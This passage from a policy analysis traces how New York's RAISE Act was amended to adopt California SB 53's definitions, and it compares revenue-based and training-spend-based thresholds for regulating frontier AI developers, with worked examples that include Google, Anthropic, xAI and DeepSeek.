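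The letter's signatories also objected that the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project shared by New York's universities. They asked why any of these models should be exempt if they are inherently dangerous. The bill's first print did not name Empire AI, so the signatories were presumably referring to its exemption for academic research. Their argument is still good, because training a model at a university does not make it safer. But the exemption probably mattered little in practice, since few universities can spend $100 million on a training run.

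Several other objections in the letter correspond to changes in the later prints:

- The signatories said that fines based on spending penalised research. The second print made the fines fixed sums. This lowered the maximum for developers with more than $200 million in total compute costs and raised it for those with less.
- They said the bill would regulate developers with no ties to New York. The second print limited it to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.
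- They said developers would be responsible for misuse they could not foresee. The final print held a developer responsible for harm by someone else only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm.
- They singled out the yearly audits, which the final print dropped.

The letter may not have caused the changes, since Bores was also discussing the text with AI companies. He told Transformer that some of them had engaged in detail, while venture capital groups in California had declined to propose specific edits. Zvi reported that Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill and was reportedly calling legislators.

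The signatories preferred a law aimed at specific misuse of AI, but the sponsors kept the $100 million trigger and made concessions mainly on audits, fines and liability. Based on Zvi's party-by-party counts, the Assembly passed the bill 119 to 22 and the Senate passed it 58 to 1.

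## The RAISE Act as amended: adopting California's definitions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Hochul did not respond until December, after Newsom had signed SB 53. On December 9 she sent back a draft that replaced the entire text with California's law, almost word for word. Lapowsky first reported this in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, after speaking to two people who had read the draft. The draft removed the sponsors' test of $100 million in training spending and their clause on distilled models, and defined a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million.

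### The case for one standard

When Hochul signed the act, she said it created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, had said a week earlier that New York's approach "should be a model for the nation".

OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that similar laws in two large state economies were good for AI policy overall. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the combination "a big step in the right direction", though he preferred a single federal standard. Tech:NYC (2025), the technology industry's lobbying group in New York, said aligning the laws would reduce "patchwork policy" and give clearer expectations to companies that operate across state lines.

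Having the same duties in both states saves companies some work. A large developer can publish one safety framework for California and New York, and one report for each new model. Under New York's original text, it would have needed a safety protocol that met a different standard from California's. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) concluded that developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden predicted by advocates of federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

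Sharing a trigger saves developers much less work. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), both versions of the act cover the most advanced developers. Google would have had to value its training runs at cloud prices to confirm that it had spent more than $100 million, but that is little work for a company that spends many times that amount.

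The shared trigger matters more to a company with $300 million in revenue and a $120 million frontier model. It would have had the lighter duties in California and the full duties in New York. Hochul's rewrite gave it the lighter duties in both states, but the company benefits mostly from having fewer duties and only a little from having matching rules. Hochul could also have copied California's duties and kept the sponsors' trigger. Companies covered in both states would then have prepared the same documents for each, and the states would have differed only in which companies had those duties. Uniformity is therefore a better argument for common duties than for a revenue test.

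Members of Congress later borrowed from the state laws in two proposals. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, largely followed the state definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. H.R. 9925, a House bill from the following month, also kept California's 10^26 compute threshold but changed its revenue test by combining revenue with spending on AI development, according to PolicyRisk.

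### The sponsors' case against copying SB 53

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Bores and Gounardes called it "groundbreaking" in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) and urged New York to act too. They objected only to treating it as the most that a state should require. One of Lapowsky's sources said that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling".

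Lapowsky added that a copy of SB 53 would be largely redundant. When one state copies another's privacy law, its residents gain new rights. SB 53 instead puts duties on companies, and the large developers already had to meet them in California. The main difference would be that New York's Attorney General could also punish violations. One source saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

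That argument is good for published documents, since a New Yorker can read a framework that a company publishes for California. It is weaker for incident reports, which go to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, because New York would have no right to receive them without its own law.

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that the sponsors also wanted to keep computational cost as the trigger. They had in mind both well-funded start-ups with few sales and Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue than American ones.

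The sponsors had included the distillation clause so that the act would reach companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the outputs of larger ones. A source told Lapowsky that by dropping it, "They just let China off the hook." But under the original act, a company that distilled someone else's model had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million in chip rental, so it would have had to train about eighteen models at that price to pass the threshold. The original act could still have covered a Chinese developer that spent on the American scale.

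The AI Alliance had made the opposite complaint while campaigning against the original bill, arguing that a spending test penalised well-resourced American developers and left out smaller foreign ones. Judging by the act's wording, the Alliance was more accurate about DeepSeek than Lapowsky's source was.

### The agreement of December 19

New York's governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but can't edit it. Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused California's text, and one of Lapowsky's sources described her message as "Take it or leave it." Both houses had passed the bill with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but New York's legislature very rarely overrides vetoes. Hochul had until December 20 to decide.

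City & State described an early stalemate in which the governor treated her draft as a best offer. Legislative leaders then negotiated several of their provisions back in, and she signed the bill on December 19. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists gains including faster incident reports, more detailed safety plans, higher fines for repeat violations and a new state office, none of which changed the definition of who must comply.

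Hochul never said publicly why she preferred revenue. In her approval message, she complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the clarifications she had agreed with the legislature, which were safety frameworks with standardised criteria and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither concerns coverage. Her complaint fits parts of the old definitions, such as the undefined "final training run" and the requirement that a distilled model have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but not the $100 million threshold, which was as specific as the $500 million one that replaced it.

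### Why the signed statute had the old thresholds

Hochul signed the bill the legislature had passed in June, so the $100 million test, the distillation clause, the release ban and the $30 million maximum fine all became law. The agreed changes were only promised for a later bill. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, warned that the revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

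Published descriptions from those weeks often combine the two versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared New York with California in a table that listed New York's harm threshold of 100 deaths from the signed text and its maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million from the agreement. Andrews wrote that the law covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That was not yet true in December, and under the agreed text smaller frontier developers also have duties.

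Legislators introduced the promised changes in both houses in January 2026:

- January 6: The Assembly version, A. 9449, appears a day before the new session opens.
- January 8: Gounardes introduces the Senate version, S. 8828, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).
- January 28: S. 8828 goes to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee, as BillTrack50 recorded.
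- March 11: The Assembly passes S. 8828.
- March 20: The legislature delivers it to Hochul.
- March 27: Hochul signs it as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

The last three dates come from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, ninety days after it became law. It was therefore technically in force for eight days before Hochul signed its replacement, which moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. Those eight days probably had no practical effect, because the Attorney General had little reason to enforce a text that both sides had agreed to repeal.

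### The old and new definitions

S. 8828 repealed the whole article and wrote a new one. The New York State Senate's text changed almost every part of the definitions except the compute figure:

| | As signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
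| Later fine-tuning by the developer | No rule | Counts towards the total |
| Cost of the model | Compute cost above $100 million | No condition |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if distillation cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Who has duties | "Large developers" | All "frontier developers", with more duties for "large" ones |
| Financial test for the company | More than $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue last year, including affiliates, for the extra duties only |
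| When a developer first qualifies | After training a frontier model | On starting to train one |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Takes over the seller's duties | No rule |
| Academic research | Exempt at any accredited college or university | Exempt at those in New York State, and at Empire AI |

The amendments extended the act to companies with cheaper training runs. Any company that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is now a frontier developer, regardless of cost. The original cost condition, like SB 1047's, would have excluded more of these companies as computing prices fell. Unlike SB 1047's, its $100 million threshold was not adjusted for inflation.

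The narrower definitions mainly affect companies that spend heavily but earn little, which moved from the full duties to the lighter ones. Cheap distilled models are no longer covered, although a distilled model can still qualify if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations.

Six invented companies show both effects:

| Company | As signed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a $250 million model with 2 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties |
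| Trained the same model, revenue of $20 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| Trained a $90 million model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $20 million | No duties | Lighter duties |
| Trained the same $90 million model, revenue of $2 billion | No duties | Full duties |
| Halfway through its first run of 2 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $2 billion | No duties | Full duties |
| Trained a $250 million model that only predicts protein structures, revenue of $2 billion | Full duties | No duties |

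Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of developers with additional obligations. This is true for companies with low revenue, but the amendment also added companies to the heavier tier, as the fourth and fifth rows show. The added companies have high revenue and either a relatively cheap frontier model or a first one that is unfinished, so there may not be many.

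The "full duties" in the second column are also fewer than those in the first. The amended act has no release ban, and a developer now has to report the theft of its model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. The lighter tier is much like California's but lacks its whistleblower protection. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so a start-up with a $250 million model, which could previously have been fined $10 million for a first violation, no longer faces a fine under the act's penalty clause.

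The amendment also narrowed "deploy" to exclude a company's own use of its model. If a company has no customers and uses its frontier model for its own drug research, it no longer has to publish anything about the model unless its revenue puts it in the heavier tier.

The amended act also lacks a rule on buyers. A drug company with $30 billion in revenue that bought all the rights to a frontier model but never trained one would have no duties under the act.

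As under SB 53, a developer can now return to the lighter tier when its revenue falls, even if its models have become more capable. The original act counted cumulative spending, which cannot fall, so a company that passed $100 million remained a large developer.

### What New York kept beyond California's law

The sponsors accepted California's definitions and obtained somewhat stricter duties:

- **Incident reports:** Frontier developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the time starts when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Berman and Oberfield reported strong efforts to move the deadline to 15 days.
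- **Safety frameworks:** Large frontier developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks. Hochul's draft had asked how they "approach" them.
- **A dedicated office:** A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write rules, including rules that require companies to report or publish more.
- **Registration and fees:** Large frontier developers must file a statement every two years that names their main owners, and together they pay the office's costs.
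- **Fines:** The maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. California's stays at $1 million.

Registration makes coverage easier to check than it was under the sponsors' version, because the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Outsiders often can't see a private company's revenue any more than its training costs, but they can easily see whether it is on the list. A developer that fails to file when required can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", which the act never defines, though it presumably means a large frontier developer's frontier model.

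The amended act also still covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, a limit that SB 53 doesn't have. MultiState thought this limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

### The campaign against the bill

Most of the documented opposition concerned duties and liability. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) is a May 29, 2025 letter to legislative leaders from about thirty venture investors, including partners at Union Square Ventures and SV Angel. They objected to outside audits, which the legislature removed before passage, and to liability for open-source developers. They warned of a crushing burden on "individual developers and smaller teams", though few of these could spend $100 million on training.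 They did not ask for a different threshold.

Five days after the bill passed, the trade group NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) warned first of a patchwork of state laws, then made arguments about liability, vague standards, innovation and compelled speech. Hedger did not propose a different trigger and preferred federal regulation to any state law.

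The best-documented spending is by the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found state disclosures showing that the group signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One firm, J Strategies, planned "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting local supporters and organising petitions. The group had also spent more than $100,000 since the start of June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went on Google ads about the act, and these ads appeared more than six million times.

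Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported in August that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. The sponsors said opponents had spent "millions". Transformer's report itemises a few hundred thousand dollars, but it covers only one group's spending and leaves out the large companies.

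Another advertising campaign began on November 23. According to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, the ads warned that the act would slow a technology sector with 400,000 jobs. The Verge asked several universities connected with the campaign whether they knew about it. Only Northeastern replied, but it did not comment before publication.

Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It began running attack ads in his district the same week that Hochul sent back her draft. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the ads said the act would "crush jobs". One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared Hochul. But Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought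 in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Devoe said donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. The timing suggests that the ads may have influenced her, but a source's gut reaction is poor evidence of her motive, and work on the rewrite probably began before the ads did.

Supporters mostly wanted Hochul to sign the bill as it was. More than 150 parents asked her to do so on December 12, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* (Field, 2025). Their letter said some had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media (Tech Oversight, 2025). Transformer also listed labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters, and cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the legislation. These endorsements show support for a safety law, but they don't show that supporters preferred a coverage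 trigger based on spending to one based on revenue.

### Requests about coverage

Few groups commented specifically on the definitions. The AI Alliance made the most detailed objections. It argued that the act ignored what models could do and selected developers "solely on the basis of expenditure on compute". In its letter to legislative leaders, the group also complained of "outdated metrics". It said the distillation clause would make an open-source developer assess the risks of every smaller model that someone else distilled from its own. This overstated the duty, though the original act did require developers to describe tests of whether their model could help create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

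The amendment removed both features the Alliance disliked, the distillation clause and the spending test. It did not add a capabilities test, although the Alliance's argument would have supported one.

Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups had made a broader request, urging major changes and suggesting a text closer to SB 53. That request included California's revenue test, but a company could have made it to remove the release ban or the $30 million fines. OpenAI and Google both have well over $500 million in revenue, so the new test did not move either of them into the lighter tier. It helps well-funded start-ups with low sales. Their investors campaigned for a veto, which would have helped the start-ups more. No published letter or report from the campaign records anyone asking specifically for a revenue threshold.

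Hochul's draft also went further than one industry group had asked. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and the draft did not follow those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, a wish to match California explains the draft better than the local industry's requests do.

### The threat of federal preemption

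President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, two days after Hochul sent back her draft. The order provided for Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the commission had the authority to override state laws. They thought only Congress was likely to succeed in doing so, though two attempts in Congress had already failed that year.

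The threat gave Hochul a reason to choose a text that large companies could accept, since they would then have less reason to lobby for preemption. Some people had already suggested SB 53 as a basis for a national standard. But copying it may have been risky, because a leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law. The published order omitted it. Phillips-Robins and Singer took this as a sign that neither state's law was still a main target, and thought many companies were unlikely to lobby hard against either one.

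## Whether revenue or training spending picks out the right developers

California and New York now both use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the full duties. The sponsors of New York's original act wanted to use training spending instead. Wiener, Bores and Gounardes all said they wanted to regulate the leading companies and spare start-ups, so the dispute is about whether revenue or training spending better separates the two groups.

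### The argument for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for a test based on the developer. The Carnegie Endowment published it the day before Wiener rewrote SB 53 as a disclosure bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law must use some rough proxy for danger, but they think training compute became a worse one in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such a model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, and training compute does not measure that time. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. They think the mini models were probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

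They also expect training compute to become harder to count. If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, a drafter has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. A covered model might also discover a better design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful new model below the threshold. Two states with the same compute threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

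Some of the risks they describe don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A law that regulates only large models misses these risks, but one that regulates the company can cover its security, hiring and internal controls.

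Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law regulates many banks as institutions, with different rules for different sizes. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI systems are more like a bank's products than like medicines, since a developer's weak security can endanger a system that hundreds of millions of people already use. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because development is slow and a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous through its maker's later actions.

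They found problems with two alternatives. If the law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities. A law based on how AI is used could burden many more people. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill on automated decisions. Under that bill, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

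SB 53 follows only part of this advice. It requires large developers to describe their security and internal governance, which no test of a model would reveal. But most of its duties still concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If o3-mini used less than that, OpenAI would not have had to include it in its framework or publish a report on it, regardless of OpenAI's revenue.

The act also has to distinguish between models, because a developer must produce a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written before the final vote, asked whether the original developer would have to update its report after someone else modified its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach avoids the problem by having a company disclose at regular intervals what it has found in any of its models. SB 53 requires regular disclosure of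 this kind only for the risks of internal use.

### Research spending is a different test from revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan base coverage on spending instead of revenue. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They say a legislature could change the figure or count only spending on compute. They also describe a hybrid that combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with yearly spending. SB 53 has the same structure but uses revenue in place of spending.

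Some of their reasons apply equally well to revenue. A high threshold for either revenue or training spending spares small companies and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on a handful of firms. They estimate that five to ten American developers are at the frontier. They also argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do. This is true of Google under either measure, but a young company's revenue can grow tenfold in a year.

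Their main reason applies only to spending. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research is almost certainly working on advanced systems, while a company with $1 billion in revenue may sell groceries. SB 53 deals with this by also requiring 10^26 operations, so the revenue threshold only has to distinguish among companies that already train frontier models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text as published by AGORA, indicates the threshold's purpose by requiring the Department of Technology to review the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is an incomplete measure of resources, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything.

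One objection to company-based tests is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already combine companies under common control in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue together with the developer's.

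They concede more to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders. They would still regulate the leaders in that case, because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own. For the other companies, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest heavy investment in protecting infrastructure from attack, and separate rules for a second group of companies if that group is small enough to identify.

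### "Model risk, not developer size"

In a September 2025 letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a powerful and possibly risky model. They also quoted the Working Group's warning against generic company-size thresholds, though that warning applies less to SB 53, which uses its size threshold only for developers of frontier models.

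The associations are right on the principle, because two identical models are equally dangerous whatever their developers earn. *More on SB 53* made the same point: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." Wiener had defended the threshold only in terms of what start-ups can afford.

DeepSeek is a poor example for the associations' argument, however, because SB 53's revenue test did not exempt it. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

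6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3's training used about a thirtieth of the compute threshold, so the model would have been outside the act even if Wiener had deleted the revenue condition, as the letter's heading implies he should. To cover V3, he would have had to lower the threshold to around 3 × 10^24 operations or find a test of what models can do. The associations asked for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models" but did not say how to measure the risk.

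The letter is also surprising because the Chamber of Commerce, which signed it, had told the Assembly in 2024 that it was worried about SB 1047's effect on start-ups. A year later, it objected that SB 53 exempted them. The two positions are compatible if the Chamber wanted a law that left harmless start-ups alone and covered dangerous ones. But in the rest of the letter, the associations asked for lighter duties, including a 60-day period to correct violations without a penalty, and nothing there suggests that they wanted more companies to face the bill's existing requirements.

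Groups that objected to the exemption may have wanted their members' smaller competitors to bear the same costs, or seen the exemption as a weakness that would help them defeat or soften the whole bill. *More on SB 53* openly took a view of this kind, arguing that the bill's costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size, but that an exemption based on revenue made little sense if the legislature believed in the risks. These motives don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that an objection to the exemption isn't evidence of support for covering more companies.

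### The objection to a sharp cut-off

*More on SB 53* also objected to the threshold on economic grounds. It said economists generally dislike rules that impose different costs on companies doing the same thing, because companies near the threshold then have a reason to stay small. Its example was France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. A 2016 study of those rules by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms with just under 50 employees.

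The incentive is probably much weaker for an AI company near $500 million in revenue. Suppose the full duties cost $2 million a year more than the lighter ones, and the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It gains by turning away customers only if it can get below the threshold by giving up less than $10 million in sales:

$2 million ÷ 0.20 = $10 million

Only a company that expects annual revenue between $500 million and $510 million has a reason to hold back sales. If its annual revenue doubles every year, it passes through that range in about ten days. A company that sells at a loss gives up no profit by selling less, but its investors usually fund it to grow. It is easier to move a few large invoices from December to January, which can delay the full duties by a year.

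A threshold on training spending, like one on compute, gives developers a stronger incentive to stay below it, because doing so saves money. Under the original RAISE Act, a developer planning a $103 million run could cut it by $4 million and have no duties. It could also change what it counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a rule that ignores discarded work or counts only end-to-end training by keeping much of the development process out of the total. The original RAISE Act counted only the "final training run".

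How many duties a developer gains at the threshold also matters. Under the original RAISE Act, a developer that crossed it went from no duties to all of them, whereas under SB 53 a frontier developer already has lighter duties before its revenue passes $500 million. SB 53's lighter tier therefore partly addresses both the economists' objection and the associations' objection that small companies escape.

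*More on SB 53* raised two further problems with company-wide revenue. First, a large company outside AI would have the full duties as soon as it trained its own frontier model. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, according to a NAICS Association figure cited in the post, and most of them are banks, hospitals, retailers or other businesses outside AI. The post conceded that this problem would rarely matter, because such companies will nearly always license a model from someone else. Second, an AI laboratory with billions from investors but few sales would have only the lighter duties.

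The other problem is outsourcing. Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue pays an independent start-up $250 million to train a frontier model for it. The start-up is the frontier developer, and if it has no other large customer, it stays in SB 53's lighter tier. The bank has no duties because it trained nothing and doesn't control the start-up. The original RAISE Act handled this case better because the start-up would have had full duties once it spent more than $100 million of the bank's money on computing for the model.

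### Six developers under four definitions

The table below applies the four definitions to real developers as if all were in force in 2026. The second column uses the final text of SB 1047, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces. The third uses the spending test that New York's legislature passed, which Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares with SB 53's. The last two columns also apply to the amended RAISE Act if the model has a link to New York, because that act's definitions match those in SB 53.

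| Developer | Final SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53: frontier developer | SB 53: large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) |
| Anthropic | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | Yes (own statement) | Yes (own statement) |
| xAI with its affiliates | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) |
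| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, if it still has no large revenue |
| DeepSeek, judged by V3 | No | No | No | No |
| Company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model with 10^24 operations | No | No | No | No |
| The same company, using 5 × 10^25 operations | Yes | No | Probably not | Probably not |

Alphabet, Google's parent, had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so only the compute test could be in doubt. Google has not published the training compute of its recent Gemini models. Outsiders have to infer it from the company's spending on data centres and its models' performance, both of which suggest training runs far above the thresholds.

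Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which is better evidence of its status under the law than any outside estimate. Its status would have been less clear a year earlier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was not a 10^26-operation model, but that future models would be much bigger. None of the four definitions would have covered either Sonnet model, although Anthropic was already one of the leading developers.

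**xAI.** Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would cost about $700 million, and the hourly price would have to fall below 29 cents to bring the cost under $100 million. xAI is a closer case on revenue. Bloomberg reported that it had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, so its own sales that year were probably below $500 million. But xAI had bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, whose 2025 revenue Reuters put at $15 billion to $16 billion, bought xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX before that purchase, so they were already affiliates under SB 53. Without the affiliate rule, xAI might have had only the lighter duties, even though Grok 4 used several times the threshold amount of training compute.

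Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product, so it can easily afford a run of 10^26 operations, which would cost less than 5% of that at the earlier price of $139 million. Transformer described it as a company thought to be doing large training runs, but outsiders don't know how large. If it has finished a run above both thresholds, it would have had the full duties under New York's original act and has the lighter ones under SB 53. Alphabet has invested in the company, but Alphabet's revenue counts only if Alphabet controls it.

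The DeepSeek row uses V3 because DeepSeek published that model's compute and cost, and because the 2025 dispute was about its models from that period. The company has since released newer models, so the row does not establish its current status. Its revenue is also uncertain. In March 2025, it published a theoretical income of $562,027 for one day, or about $205 million a year, and said its actual revenue was much lower. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer. If he controls both, the fund's fees count under the affiliate rule. A fund that manages $8 billion, earns 40% in a year and keeps a fifth of the gain would take in $640 million. If DeepSeek trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a good year for High-Flyer on the Chinese stock market could therefore put the company in the heavier tier.

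At $2 an hour, a company fine-tuning another developer's model would spend about $1.4 million on 10^24 operations and about $69 million on 5 × 10^25. SB 1047 covered the larger job if the original model was covered, because the job exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. New York's original act did not, because its threshold was $100 million. SB 53 probably covers neither job, because its definition seems to count only the developer's own compute, but no court has confirmed that reading. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, describes compute as cumulative across training and later modifications. A reader of *More on SB 53* also asked why a fine-tuning company would not have to include the original run.

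The law firm DLA Piper (2025) compared the two states' definitions in December and found it unclear whether either law would cover a developer that the other doesn't. The table has no confirmed example either. The fine-tuning company is the closest case, but only SB 1047 clearly covers it. A developer whose only frontier model cost $90 million, as in the earlier example, would have duties in California and none under New York's original act. Nobody outside the industry can name such a developer, because developers of closed models rarely publish their compute or its cost.

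SB 53 does little to solve this, because developers do not have to include a new model's training compute in its basic report. New York's list of registered companies will include only large developers, so the public may not know about a laboratory in the lighter tier until it releases a frontier model. The total number of frontier developers is probably small. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cited an Epoch projection that there would be about ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026, and that the number would grow rapidly afterwards. Several of those ten would come from the same few companies.

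### The revenue test's delay

Suppose a start-up has no revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. It plans to spend $1.2 billion on AI research in 2026. In June it begins to train a $250 million model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, finishes in November, and starts selling access in February 2027. If all the laws and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger applied, the company would be covered from these dates:

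| Definition | Start of coverage |
|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | January 2026, because of its planned spending |
| Final SB 1047 | Before training begins in June 2026 |
| SB 53, lighter duties | When training begins in June 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed | When training ends in November 2026 |
| SB 53, full duties | January 1, 2028 |

If its sales are spread evenly over the eleven months from February, the company passes $500 million in late April 2027. It then stays in the lighter tier for eight more months, during which it can release new frontier models without a safety framework. If the test instead added up revenue over the last four quarters at the end of each quarter, the company would become a large developer in July 2027, six months earlier, but would have less notice.

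A takeover may remove the delay. SB 53 counts the revenue a developer had "together with its affiliates" in the preceding year, but it doesn't specify whether this means last year's affiliates or today's. Suppose a company with $30 billion in revenue buys the start-up in March 2027. On the more natural reading, which counts today's affiliates, the start-up would become a large developer that month because its new owner had the revenue in 2026. On the other reading, it would remain in the lighter tier until January 2028.

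The delay could have affected Anthropic, for example. Amodei said that its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024. Total revenue for the year was about $390 million if the annualised figure rose by a steady percentage each month, or about $550 million if it rose by a steady dollar amount. Fast-growing companies usually follow the first pattern more closely, so Anthropic probably earned less than $500 million in 2024, though these figures don't rule out that it earned more. It certainly passed $500 million in 2025, since its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of the year and the company reported that it had exceeded $5 billion by August.

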